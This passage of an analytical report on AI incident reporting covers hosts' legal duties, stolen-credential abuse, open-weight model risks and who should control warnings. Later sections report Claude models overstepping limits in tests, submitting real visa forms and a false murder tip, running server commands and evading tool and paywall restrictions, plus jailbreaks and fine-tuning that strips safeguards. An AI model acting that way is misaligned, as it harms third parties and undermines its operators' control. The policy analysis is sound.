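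Giving Anthropic access to a customer's data also creates legal work. The customer may have to amend its data protection agreements, add Anthropic to its list of processors and reconsider its legal basis for using the data. A US healthcare company needs a special agreement with any firm that handles patient records on its behalf, and a company that has this agreement with AWS may not have one with Anthropic. European customers worried that US authorities could demand data that Anthropic held.

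Some of these complaints came from anonymous Reddit users, so they are weak evidence of how many customers objected. But Anthropic has since conceded, in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, that many customers found it difficult to use models with data retention, especially in regulated industries. Some customers must follow rules about who may see legal advice or drug safety reports, so they want their own trained staff to do any human review.

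Anthropic's answer, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, lets eligible customers store the records in their own cloud accounts. Anthropic's automated systems search the records for serious misuse, including signs of stolen credentials, and send any flags directly to the customer. No one at Anthropic has to read the records. Anthropic planned to make the scheme broadly available in autumn 2026. Meanwhile, eligible Bedrock customers can use Fable without any records being stored until 31 December.

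This should work well when someone has stolen a customer's credentials, because the warning goes straight to the customer, who can cancel them. It works less well if a flag reveals a weakness in the model that affects other customers. The customer would hear of the weakness first but could not fix it, and Anthropic's announcement does not require the customer to pass the news back.

Confidentiality can also limit what a developer does with the evidence it has. Under the Bedrock contract, prompts and outputs are the customer's confidential information. Anthropic may share them only with staff, agents and advisers who need them, unless the law requires wider disclosure. It could not simply forward a dangerous conversation to OpenAI to show it a flaw that both companies' models might have.

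These are good reasons to protect the text of customers' prompts, but a useful warning can often omit that text. AWS could tell Anthropic, without naming the customer or quoting prompts, that a certain kind of request was getting past Fable's safeguards. AWS's published rules neither promise nor clearly forbid such a notice.

### Storm-2139

Storm-2139 is Microsoft's name for a group that used stolen credentials to abuse AI services, including the OpenAI models that Microsoft hosts. According to Microsoft's court complaint, the company discovered in late July 2024 that someone was using paying customers' access keys to make content that broke its rules. It investigated and found that the keys had been stolen, some of them from American companies. The group had also sold access to other people, who made, among other things, sexual images of celebrities without their consent.

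Microsoft cancelled the group's access and strengthened its safeguards. In December 2024 its Digital Crimes Unit, a team of lawyers and investigators, sued ten unnamed people in a federal court in Virginia, alleging among other things that they had broken the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The court let Microsoft seize a website central to the operation. Microsoft announced the case in January 2025, after the court had unsealed the documents. It had discovered the abuse more than five months earlier.

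The seizure and the publicity seem to have unsettled the group. Members speculated online about who the defendants were, some published personal details of Microsoft's lawyers, and others wrote to the lawyers blaming one another. In February 2025 Microsoft amended its complaint to name four defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It said it had also identified two people in the United States but was withholding their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations. It also said it was preparing referrals to police in the US and abroad.

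Microsoft was well placed to do all this because it had the account records, could cancel the keys and could afford to go to court. OpenAI could not have detected the abuse from the prompts, since Microsoft doesn't let it see them. Microsoft's public announcements describe what it told the court and the police but not what, if anything, it told OpenAI. The two companies may well have talked privately, as they were close partners and the group had found ways past safeguards on OpenAI's models. If they didn't, OpenAI would not have known to look for the same behaviour on its own service until the January announcement.

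The delay before the announcement is easier to defend. Microsoft asked the court to seal the case to keep the defendants from destroying evidence before the website was seized. A private warning would have been less risky than a public one, and could have gone to other hosts that the group might have targeted with other stolen keys.

### What the law requires hosts to report

Cloud companies do have some legal duties to report what they find, although none was designed for dangerous AI models.

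In the United States, an online service provider that learns of apparent child sexual abuse material on its service must report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which passes reports to the police. The largest providers face fines of up to $850,000 for a first deliberate failure to report and $1 million for later ones. AWS tells Bedrock customers that it "may" file such a report, but this only secures their permission. If the statute applies, AWS must report the material once it has actual knowledge of it. The law does not require providers to search for such material, so a host that stores nothing may have less to report.

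The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting companies to alert the authorities promptly if they learn of anything that makes them suspect a crime threatening someone's life or safety. Cloud storage counts as hosting. It is less clear whether a company that answers a prompt and then deletes it is hosting anything, but one that keeps prompts for 30 days might find it harder to argue that the duty doesn't apply.

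The EU's main cybersecurity directive, NIS2, covers cloud companies directly. They must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours and normally a final report a month later. Where appropriate, they must also tell customers whose service is likely to suffer. The rules cover incidents that disrupt a service or cause serious damage. Theft of many customers' keys might qualify if the losses were large enough. A paying customer's use of a model to plan an attack on someone else probably would not, because the host's own service is working normally.

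None of these laws requires a host to tell a developer that someone has got past its model's safeguards, or to warn other hosts that sell the same model when it suspends a customer. The child protection centre or the police might receive a report about an image while the developer whose model made it is not told. The gap is wider for open-weight models, since the developer may have no continuing role in the service.

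### Know-your-customer rules

Since 2021, the US government has considered a "know-your-customer" duty for cloud companies, similar to the one that requires banks to establish who their customers are. That January, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to propose rules for checking foreign customers' identities, because foreign hackers were renting American servers to hide where their attacks came from. President Biden's AI order of October 2023 added a duty to report foreign customers who trained powerful AI models.

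The department proposed a rule covering both in January 2024. It would have required cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify foreign customers' identities, keep records and certify compliance each year. They would also have had to report any foreign customer who used their computers to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The public could comment until the end of April 2024, and no final rule appears to have followed. In January 2025, Trump revoked Biden's order, the main basis for the part about AI training, but left his own 2021 order in place. Cloud companies currently have no general federal duty to verify who their customers are.

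Supporters of the proposed rule argue that anonymous accounts make abuse easier, because a suspended customer can return under a new name. Verified identities would also help investigators trace an attack. When agents posted on the German wiki from Microsoft's cloud, for example, Microsoft was best placed to identify the customer behind the addresses. But having a customer's name on record helps a victim only if the host is willing or obliged to act on it, and the proposed rule would not have required Microsoft to answer a wiki moderator's email.

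Cloud companies objected to the cost of identity checks and warned that foreign customers might move to providers outside the United States. The checks would also make cloud companies collect more personal information, which thieves could steal. Serious criminals can evade the checks with false documents or front companies. The Commerce Department partly addressed the complaint about cost by proposing to exempt companies with good programmes for deterring abuse.

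Storm-2139 shows a more basic limit of identity checks, which would not have stopped anyone from using keys stolen from real businesses. Monitoring accounts for sudden changes in behavior would have been more useful, and Anthropic gives such monitoring as one reason for storing traffic.

The proposed rule might not have covered the marketplaces anyway. It defined the services it covered as those that let customers run software they choose, such as an operating system on a rented server. Someone who sends prompts to Claude on Bedrock is using a model that AWS has already set up, so the definition seems to exclude that use. If the Commerce Department revives the rule to deal with AI misuse, it would need to mention hosted models explicitly. Requiring hosts to pass anonymised warnings to the models' developers would probably improve safety more than the identity checks.

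## Warnings about open-weight models that cannot be recalled

When a hosted model turns out to be dangerous, the host can suspend customers and the developer can take the model off sale. Anyone can download, copy, alter and run the trained parameters of an open-weight model, so nobody can cut off access to it in these ways or recall it. A warning about such a model can still change what people do.

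### Why a released model stays released

The weights are ordinary computer files, so anyone who has them can keep them, run them and pass them on, even if the developer deletes its own download page. The developer has no full list of these people, and many of them use the model on private machines, where no developer or host sees the prompts. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* points out that whoever runs the model is then responsible for controlling access, keeping logs and watching for misuse.

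Altered copies are even harder to trace. People often fine-tune an open-weight model, which means training it further for their own purposes, and publish the result under a new name. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), which investigated American companies' use of Chinese models jointly with another House committee, found that such copies end up inside other products with no disclosure of their origin. A travel company might run a renamed copy in its booking assistant and never realise that a warning about the original applied to its product. Replacing a copy can take months. The committees want American models to win this market, but the difficulty would be the same with a French or American model.

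Fine-tuning can also remove a model's safeguards, which the committees estimate costs a few thousand dollars in computing. *Beyond the binary*, a 2025 report from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, cites research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safety training with small changes that standard tests often missed. Good test results for the original model are therefore weak evidence that modified copies are safe.

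A warning can still have some effect. The main download sites can remove the model, and companies that host it for others can drop it or add filters. The developer can offer a safer successor. People who may have to defend themselves against the model can prepare, and the developer and its competitors can hold back their next releases.

### Stable Diffusion 1.5

Stable Diffusion 1.5 makes pictures from written descriptions. Runway, a New York company, published it on Hugging Face in October 2022. Its training images came from LAION-5B, a list of more than five billion links to pictures on the web that the German nonprofit LAION had compiled. In 2021, Abeba Birhane and colleagues reported pornography and images of rape in an earlier LAION list.

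On 20 December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory published a study of LAION-5B, the list of online images from which Stable Diffusion 1.5's training data was drawn. He found more than 3,200 entries that he suspected were images of child sexual abuse, and outside checks confirmed about 1,000 of them. Thiel thought these images had probably influenced the model, but that it could also produce abuse images by combining what it had learned about children and about adult pornography. Removing the abuse images from the list would therefore not fix the model. He recommended that people stop distributing models based on version 1.5 that lacked added safeguards, wherever feasible.

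| Party | Response | Date | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child protection centres in the US and Canada | Received the image links from Thiel, so that they could have the pictures taken down | By December 2023 | The model, over which they had no control |
| LAION | Withdrew its lists, then published a version without 2,236 suspect links | December 2023; 30 August 2024 | Old copies of the lists, and every model already trained on them |
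| Stability AI, which had funded Stable Diffusion's development | Said that it had not released version 1.5 and hosted only filtered versions | December 2023 | Version 1.5 on Runway's page |
| Runway | Deleted its page for the model | 29 August 2024 | Copies, altered versions and private downloads |

Runway deleted its page 253 days after the warning. It described the deletion as the planned retirement of research models it no longer maintained, so Thiel's study may not have caused it. Hugging Face could also have removed the page at any time. American law required online services to report abuse images they knew about, but it did not clearly require anyone to withdraw a model trained on them.

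Programs that fetched the model from Runway's address briefly stopped working. Another account put the same files on Hugging Face, with a note that it had no connection with Runway. Altered versions also remained on Civitai, a site for sharing image models. Lloyd Richardson of the Canadian Centre for Child Protection had predicted this when the study came out. "We can't take that back," he told the Associated Press, explaining that many people already had the model on their own machines.

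Stability AI had already released a safer version, Stable Diffusion 2.0, in November 2022, after filtering explicit pictures out of its training data. Many users disliked the results and stayed with 1.5. The developer of a hosted model can move everyone to a new version by switching off the old one, but an open-weight developer has to persuade users to switch.

Removing the page in December 2023 would have reduced the number of new users over the next eight months, including those who chose the most prominent version and had never heard of the study. It would not have stopped an abuser who already had the files. The benefit would have been modest, but removal would have required very little of Runway or Hugging Face.

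### An evaluation addressed to nobody

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. The American agency CAISI gave a more technical warning in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), dated 8 July. CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers. It judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, with hacking skills similar to those of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February.

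The ExploitBench test gives a model 41 known vulnerabilities in part of the Chrome browser and measures how far it gets towards a working attack on each. GLM-5.2 earned 21.4% of the available marks. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a restricted model, earned 57.2%, and two closed models on general sale, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, earned 40.7% and 38.1%. CAISI switched off the closed models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, so ordinary customers would not get those results.

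CAISI then tested the model's safeguards. GLM-5.2 refused most of a set of 30 openly malicious requests, even when the testers used published tricks to get around its training. But it never refused any of ten ExploitBench tasks that did not state a malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models did. Someone determined to misuse GLM-5.2 could get past more of its refusals than these results suggest, because CAISI tried only prompts and did not retrain the model to remove them.

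The report's stated aims were to assess GLM-5.2 and compare it with other models. It contained no recommendations for acting on the results, and it is hard to say who should have acted. Z.ai could make its next model refuse more requests but could not alter copies that people had been downloading for three weeks. A cloud host could put filters around its own copy. Software companies could fix their vulnerabilities faster, though they already had good reason to do so before GLM-5.2 existed.

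CAISI and its British counterpart, UK AISI, were quicker to assess the next model. Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, began offering Kimi K3 through its own service on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July, when Moonshot could still have decided to withhold the weights. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting a simulated attack on a company network. It reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and finished the attack in one of ten attempts.

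Moonshot published K3's weights anyway, which was partly excusable because the results put K3 well behind the best closed models. But the period between a model's first sale and the publication of its weights is the last chance for a warning to keep the model under its developer's control. For K3 this period was planned to last 11 days, and the agencies spent seven of them on a preliminary test. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, has proposed that the US Commerce Department publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of any major Chinese release, with CISA issuing alerts. Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026) includes a Chinese translation of the proposal. A useful assessment would be hard to produce in three days, but it would leave the developer more time to respond if, like Moonshot, it sold access to the model before publishing the weights.

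### Holding back the next release

On 14 August, Z.ai announced that it would delay releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reported that a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, said this was the first time to their knowledge that a Chinese developer had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds. Z.ai added several layers of protection and arranged for approved security partners to test the model.

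*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the protections in 64% to 100% of attempts, but failed against Claude. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and has a commercial interest in the comparison. Still, two weeks of work on safeguards could not achieve much if users could later remove them. The delay was more useful for giving defenders time to prepare.

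Moonshot tried a different approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October. It removed material about cyberattacks from the training data to weaken the ability itself. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the released model solved 81% of the tasks on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with that material left in.

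Keeping knowledge out of a model is better than adding a filter, which a user can switch off, though further training could restore some of that knowledge. But Moonshot gave up only about a sixth of K3.1 Pro's improvement over the original K3, which had solved 33.3% of the test. DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test, so anyone who found K3.1 Pro too weak could download that instead. One developer's restraint has little effect if a competitor publishes a similar model, and no common standard prevents that.

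### The lag as warning time

Open-weight models usually reach the same abilities as closed models some months later, so a dangerous skill in a new closed model gives defenders early warning that anyone will soon be able to download a model with that skill.

How far open-weight models lag behind closed ones depends on the skill and the measure. Epoch AI, a research group, put the average lag since January 2026 at four months on its index of overall ability. Kimi K3.1 Pro reached the level of one closed American model within 93 days, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026), but on a separate index it was 11 to 12 points behind the best closed models. On hacking alone, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a lag of four to seven months in July, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

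When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in the spring, it deliberately gave selected defenders a head start by limiting access to them. They found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. GLM-5.3, which Fasano and colleagues consider similarly capable, arrived about five months later. It could not use the vulnerabilities that the defenders had found and fixed by then to attack up-to-date computers.

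But finding a flaw protects users only after the software's owner fixes it and they install the fix. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks after Mozilla had published them but before users had received them. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A large bank may patch its computers within days, but a school with one part-time technician could easily take the whole five months.

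The lag is also measured from a closed model's release, and developers often have the model for some time before then. A developer that told defenders about a dangerous ability when it found it, rather than at launch, would give them extra weeks to prepare without making models any less open. I think this is the most useful warning anyone can give about open-weight models, and it has to come from companies that don't make them.

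Some dangers take longer to defend against than any of these estimates allow. Five months is long enough to fix a browser but probably not to develop and distribute a vaccine.

### What openness gives in return

Open-weight models also help defenders. GLM-5.2 will work on attacks, which CAISI recorded as a weakness in its safeguards. Much the same behavior made the model useful to Hugging Face in July, when commercial models refused to read the company's logs.

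Open weights also make it easier to find a model's dangers. Unlike METR at OpenAI, CAISI needed no permission from Z.ai to study GLM-5.2, and Z.ai had no say over what CAISI published. A university could do the same if it could afford the computers.

Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) notes that users can also adapt the models to their own needs and work on them together. The fact that the models can't be recalled also protects people who rely on them. Customers who had built something on Fable 5 in June lost access to it after three days, for reasons that had nothing to do with them. A hospital that runs GLM-5.2 on its own machines can't lose access that way.

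Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, told Axios that "open-source models that are excellent should be used", a remark quoted in Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*. Nvidia sells the chips that run them, and Hugging Face's business depends on people sharing models, so neither company is a neutral judge. But open models have real benefits, which is a reason not to treat every open release as a mistake. The Centre for Future Generations would instead let developers open a model only as far as they have shown it to be safe. That seems right in principle, though nobody yet has the authority to apply it across countries.

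### Where responsibility runs out in the EU

The EU's AI Act exempts developers who publish a general-purpose model under a free and open-source licence from writing the technical documentation that other developers must write for the AI Office and for companies building on their models. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The exemption doesn't apply if the model has "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. An open-weight developer of such a model has the same duties as OpenAI, including reporting serious incidents.

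The developer of an open-weight model may have little to report, because it can't see how people use the model. Attackers broke into several of South Korea's largest banks in late September and early October. The House committees cite public reports that the attackers used a hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. If the tool ran on the attackers' own computers, DeepSeek would have learned of the attack from the news.

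The Act also lets the Commission ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. This could end a hosted model's use in Europe. The developer of an open-weight model could take down its official pages, but copies would remain available elsewhere, much as copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5 did in September 2024.

People who alter a model mostly fall outside these rules. Under guidelines that the Commission published in 2025, someone who modifies a general-purpose model generally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For a model at the 10²⁵ threshold, that is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Removing the model's safeguards would take a few thousand dollars of computing, which is well under 1% of that amount. The one-third rule sensibly exempts a small company that trains a model on its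 product catalogue, but it also exempts someone who publishes a version without safeguards.

A business that builds the altered model into a high-risk product, such as a medical device, takes on duties for that product. Someone who uses the model to commit a crime can go to prison. But a person who only uploads the dangerous version may not have to report it to anyone under the Act. The original developer has no control over that version, and private individuals who run it for non-professional purposes don't count as deployers.

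American state laws leave a similar gap. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, a memo responding to New York's RAISE Act, Matias and Zhang (2026) object that a law based on the cost and computing power of training can't account for what agents do with smaller models. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a self-spreading computer worm that adapts as it moves between devices. Matias and Zhang would judge risk by a system's autonomy, its tools and the setting in which people use it.

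They also want incident reporting to be less burdensome, and they want it to cover the whole supply chain because developers of open-weight models can't observe incidents themselves. This would bring in hosts, download sites and businesses that use the models, all of which can see things the developer can't. The author of a worm won't file a report, so the first report would have to come from a victim, as it did in July. Hugging Face eventually learned whose agents had attacked it because OpenAI had records that matched its own. The victim of an attack by an altered open-weight model may find that no company has matching records.

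## Whether a developer should control warnings about its own model

If a model runs only on company servers, its developer has records to search. This is the main reason to put the developer in charge of warnings about its model. But the developer also has the most to lose if a warning turns out to be true.

### The case for the developer

The developer holds the weights and training records, and often has logs of what the model did. Someone who reports a rogue AI agent may have encountered another company's model or a person, and the developer can often find out by searching its logs.

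The developer can also deal with the cause of a warning. After disclosing three incidents in July 2026, Anthropic paused some training and temporarily stopped the cybersecurity tests that its staff and outsiders ran on unreleased models, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). A customer or cloud host could have asked Anthropic to pause training but could not have paused it themselves.

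Dangerous details are also safer with fewer people, because each additional recipient could leak them. Making one party responsible for a warning keeps several parties from each leaving it to the others.

### The case against

A warning can cost the developer sales and delay a release. It can also lower the developer's share price, or the price investors will pay in an initial public offering such as the one Anthropic filed for in October 2026. It also creates legal risk. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) points out that a candid report records what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. That record helps prevent the next incident, but it could help a plaintiff or prosecutor just as much.

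The developer also decides what counts as an incident. OpenAI said nothing in public about its agents' posts on the German wiki because it had classed them as misalignment. If a company classes an event as minor, its own rules don't require it to report the event. This can happen without dishonesty, because managers about to launch a model may sincerely think the evidence against launching is weak.

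The arguments for giving the developer control show that it must supply evidence and make repairs, but not that it must also decide how serious an event was or when other people hear about it. The arguments against show only that the developer has a motive to misuse that control, and companies sometimes act against their interests. How developers handle warnings in practice is a better test of whether they should control them.

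### Anthropic's disclosure of October 2026

On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described how Claude models had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade a limit in one of their tools.

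The forms included 20 visa applications. By Hoefer's account, Anthropic had told the model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found and submitted the real form on a live State Department website. A department official told Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*) that the department had processed none of the applications and that nobody had compromised its systems.

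In another test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to complete tasks on randomly chosen websites. One was a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder, and the model submitted a tip saying it recalled seeing someone who matched the description. According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), the model's instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data and submitting "anything destructive", but not submitting forms in general.

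The table adds a break-in that Anthropic had disclosed a month earlier.

| What the model did | When | When Anthropic found it | When Anthropic told the affected party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke into an outside system during a cybersecurity test | January 2026 | August | By 9 September |
| Submitted one visa application | May | Late September | 8 October |
| Submitted a false murder tip | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October |
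| Submitted 19 more visa applications | August | Late September | 8 October |

Anthropic found the tip by rereading old test transcripts, and presumably found the visa applications the same way. It began this review in July with its cybersecurity tests and left tests it considered lower-risk until last. The first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three break-ins but missed the one from January because it left out a set of tests that also had internet access. Anthropic discovered the omission in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that an initial scan flagged, and found no further cases as severe as the four break-ins.

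Anthropic searched its own records and told the police and the State Department what it had found, which is good evidence for the developer's side of the argument. The tip to the police had no name or contact details, the police system had filed the notification as spam, and no officer had read it. The State Department had 20 incomplete forms and, as far as anyone has said, did not know that an AI had sent them. A rule that relied on the recipients to raise the alarm would have achieved nothing.

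The disclosure is also good evidence that the events happened. Companies rarely invent embarrassing stories about themselves, and the police and the State Department confirmed the main facts. But the disclosure can't show that the list is complete. Anthropic's first search missed a break-in, and the company discovered the mistake only because an outsider was about to see the records. Claude also did much of the later reading, and it may overlook the kind of action that another Claude model treated as acceptable. The disclosure also can't show that Anthropic's models misbehave more than those of a company that has published nothing.

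The timing is harder to defend. Anthropic said it told the police as soon as it finished its technical review. But according to the police, it found the tip and shut down the test on 28 September, and CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* dates Anthropic's notice to 7 October. A careful investigation may well take nine days, but Anthropic shouldn't have needed that long to ask the police to disregard one tip. When OpenAI realised in July that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, it told the company the same day.

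Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact". The police called the delay of about two months unacceptable, and the White House's AI task force described the use of government systems as "unauthorized and fraudulent". Anthropic is right about the results, since nobody acted on the tip or the applications, but a detective could have spent days looking for a witness who did not exist. As Novaknown objects, a spam filter in Philadelphia did more to limit the impact than anything Anthropic did.

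Silence had also become riskier by the time Anthropic disclosed the cases. The wiki story had embarrassed OpenAI in September, and AI companies had signed their accord with the White House on 29 September, the day after Anthropic found the tip. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares, and a company that hides a known problem from investors can face lawsuits. The October disclosure is therefore weak evidence of what a developer would do without this pressure, although Anthropic might have disclosed the cases anyway, as it had disclosed others in July.

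The task force responded that notifying affected parties "is not optional" and that it would not tolerate delays, though Curi and colleagues note that it named no penalties. It said this applied to every AI company, but the company it publicly criticized was one that had come forward. A developer that has not searched its old transcripts might conclude that it is safer not to start.

### Late reports about medical devices

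Makers of medical devices also report on their own products, but with a legal deadline. In the United States, a manufacturer has 30 days to tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) after learning that its device has malfunctioned or may have contributed to a death or serious injury. In urgent cases, it has five working days. Hospitals must report some events too, but manufacturers file the vast majority of reports, according to the trade publication MedTech Dive.

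In *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers* (in the medical journal The BMJ), Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues (2025) measured how well manufacturers met the 30-day reporting deadline. They examined 4,432,548 manufacturer reports that the FDA received between September 2019 and December 2022. For each, they compared the date the manufacturer said it learned of the event with the date the FDA received the report.

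| Time taken | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days or less (on time) | 3,146,957 | 71.0% |
| 31 to 180 days | 197,606 | 4.5% |
| More than 180 days | 402,891 | 9.1% |
| Unknown, because a date was missing or invalid | 685,094 | 15.5% |

BMJ Group's press release *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* put the number of reports that missed the deadline at over 1.2 million. That total includes reports without usable dates, some of which may have been on time. About 600,000 were demonstrably late, or 16% of the reports with valid dates, including 1,004 reports of deaths. Two thirds of the late reports took more than six months. The most dangerous class of device had the highest share of late reports, at 22.4% of those with valid dates, compared with 6.9% for the least dangerous.

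Three manufacturers and 13 devices accounted for more than half of the late reports, so it is hard to generalize to a typical company. The researchers could not tell why reports were late or whether the delays hurt anyone. MacKenzie (2025) writes in *About One Third of Medical Device Adverse Events* that manufacturers may have withheld some reports deliberately and needed time to verify others. The figures also depend on dates the manufacturers supplied and can't include reports that nobody sent.

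BD, the manufacturer at the top of MedTech Dive's list, said its late reports came from reviewing 2 million old service records after an inspection in March 2020, not from customer complaints it had held back. If that is right, BD looks worse in the study partly because it checked its old records. Similarly, Anthropic's long delays are visible only because it reread its transcripts. A good reporting rule would therefore treat a late discovery more leniently than a late report of something the company already knew.

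For AI, the study partly supports both sides. Most reports arrived on time even though they came from companies with an interest in delay, so self-reporting under a legal deadline can work. But some companies still reported late, and the researchers asked the FDA for warning letters and follow-up enforcement. The comparison is limited because device makers often hear of a fault from a hospital or a patient, while evidence of an AI agent's actions may sit in the developer's logs for months before anyone reads it. A 30-day limit that starts when the company becomes aware of a problem doesn't shorten that earlier delay, which was by far the longer one in Philadelphia.

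Everhart and colleagues could do this study because the FDA's database records both when the manufacturer learned of an event and when it reported the event. No public register of AI incidents allows the same calculation across developers.

### Whether anyone else is freer of conflict

Cloud hosts see some of the same evidence as developers, but the largest hosts own parts of those developers. Microsoft said in October 2025 that it held roughly 27% of OpenAI's for-profit company, a stake it valued at about $135 billion. Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic by the end of 2024, and in early 2025 the New York Times, citing court filings, reported that Google owned 14% of Anthropic. Later fundraising has probably changed these holdings. The hosts also earn money whenever a customer uses a model. All three sell their own models too, so a host could gain from exaggerating a competitor's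 problem or playing down a partner's.

Evaluators need developers' permission to do their work, and METR's reports on OpenAI and Anthropic show how much the terms of access can exclude. Evaluators can also be involved in the incident they would be judging. All four break-ins that Anthropic disclosed by September happened in tests that the same outside partner had built. Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had given Claude access to the real internet. The partner would have an interest in blaming the model rather than the configuration, and Anthropic would have the opposite interest.

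Unlike an evaluator, a government can compel a developer to act, but it is also a customer. In February 2026 the US Department of War moved to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk after contract talks broke down. Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) attributes the breakdown to two uses the company wanted to exclude, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. A department that wants fewer limits on a model has a conflict of interest in judging whether that model is dangerous. The federal task force demanded prompt disclosure and promised American leadership in AI in the same statement.

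The government letter that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June seems to have followed a warning about a model. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic says it cut access to powerful AI models* reports that, according to the company, the letter did not state the specific concern, but the company understood that officials believed they knew of a way past Fable's safeguards. If so, Anthropic could repair the safeguards but had to guess what was wrong with them. Unnamed sources told Axios, in *They screwed us* (2026), that personality differences and the speed of the technology had led officials to use a blunt instrument. Those sources were speaking about a political dispute, but Anthropic evidently still worries about how the government will treat it. Rahman's *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump* reports that a filing for the company's share offering warned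 investors that government bodies might single it out for its political engagement.

Outside researchers gain attention, and sometimes funding, from alarming discoveries, so they have a reason to publish early and describe the danger vividly. But other people can check claims based on public evidence, as volunteers did with the German wiki, and a researcher's interest in publicity usually counters a developer's interest in silence.

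None of these parties would be impartial if it were responsible for every warning. Since their interests differ, it makes more sense to divide the responsibility so that no party can suppress a warning on its own.

### Dividing the work

Dealing with a warning involves receiving the report, judging its severity, fixing the cause and deciding what to disclose. One company often does all four, but it doesn't have to.

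The developer has to receive reports because it needs the details to make a repair, but it doesn't have to be the only recipient. If the finder sends a copy to a neutral recipient at the same time, there is a dated record outside the company, and the report isn't lost if an employee sends it to the wrong team. This works less well for problems a developer finds in its own logs, because nobody outside knows about them. The developer would then have to send the copy itself, and outsiders would sometimes have to check how it had searched the logs.

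Judging severity is the task a developer has the weakest claim to keep. The developer should establish the facts, such as whether its model sent the tip and what the model's written reasoning shows, but the Philadelphia police know more than Anthropic does about how much the tip mattered. An outside judge would need a definition that doesn't depend on luck. Hoefer describes one in the voluntary practices that three US agencies published in October. Under that definition, a control incident occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's controls, whether or not anyone outside the developer is affected. The visa applications seem to fit, even though the State Department processed none of them. People could still disagree about what counts as "significant", which is a reason to give the final decision to someone other than the developer.

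The developer of a closed model must remain responsible for fixing the cause of a problem, because only the developer can change the model's training. After Claude sent police a fake murder tip, Anthropic attributed the behavior to "persistence", a tendency to keep pushing until a task is finished, and it plans to change Claude's training in response. It has also turned off live internet access for its internal tests (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police*). Hosts and deployers can add filters or suspend a product while they wait for the fix, and an evaluator can check whether it worked.

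A developer should almost always tell the party affected by what its model did. The developer usually has to send this notice itself, because only it knows what the model did, but it shouldn't be free to wait until its own investigation ends. A first notice can be short and say that the facts are uncertain.

The other is when to tell the public, and how much. The developer has some good reasons for caution. Anthropic left the names of the organisations out of its October report, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems and partly because they had asked it to. A developer should be able to argue for leaving out such details, or for more time while a flaw remains unfixed. But somebody else should set the date and rule on extensions, preferably publishing a reason for each one. The developer would still control most of the technical facts, but could no longer delay publication indefinitely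 by saying that its review was unfinished.

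## How aviation, medicine and software receive safety reports

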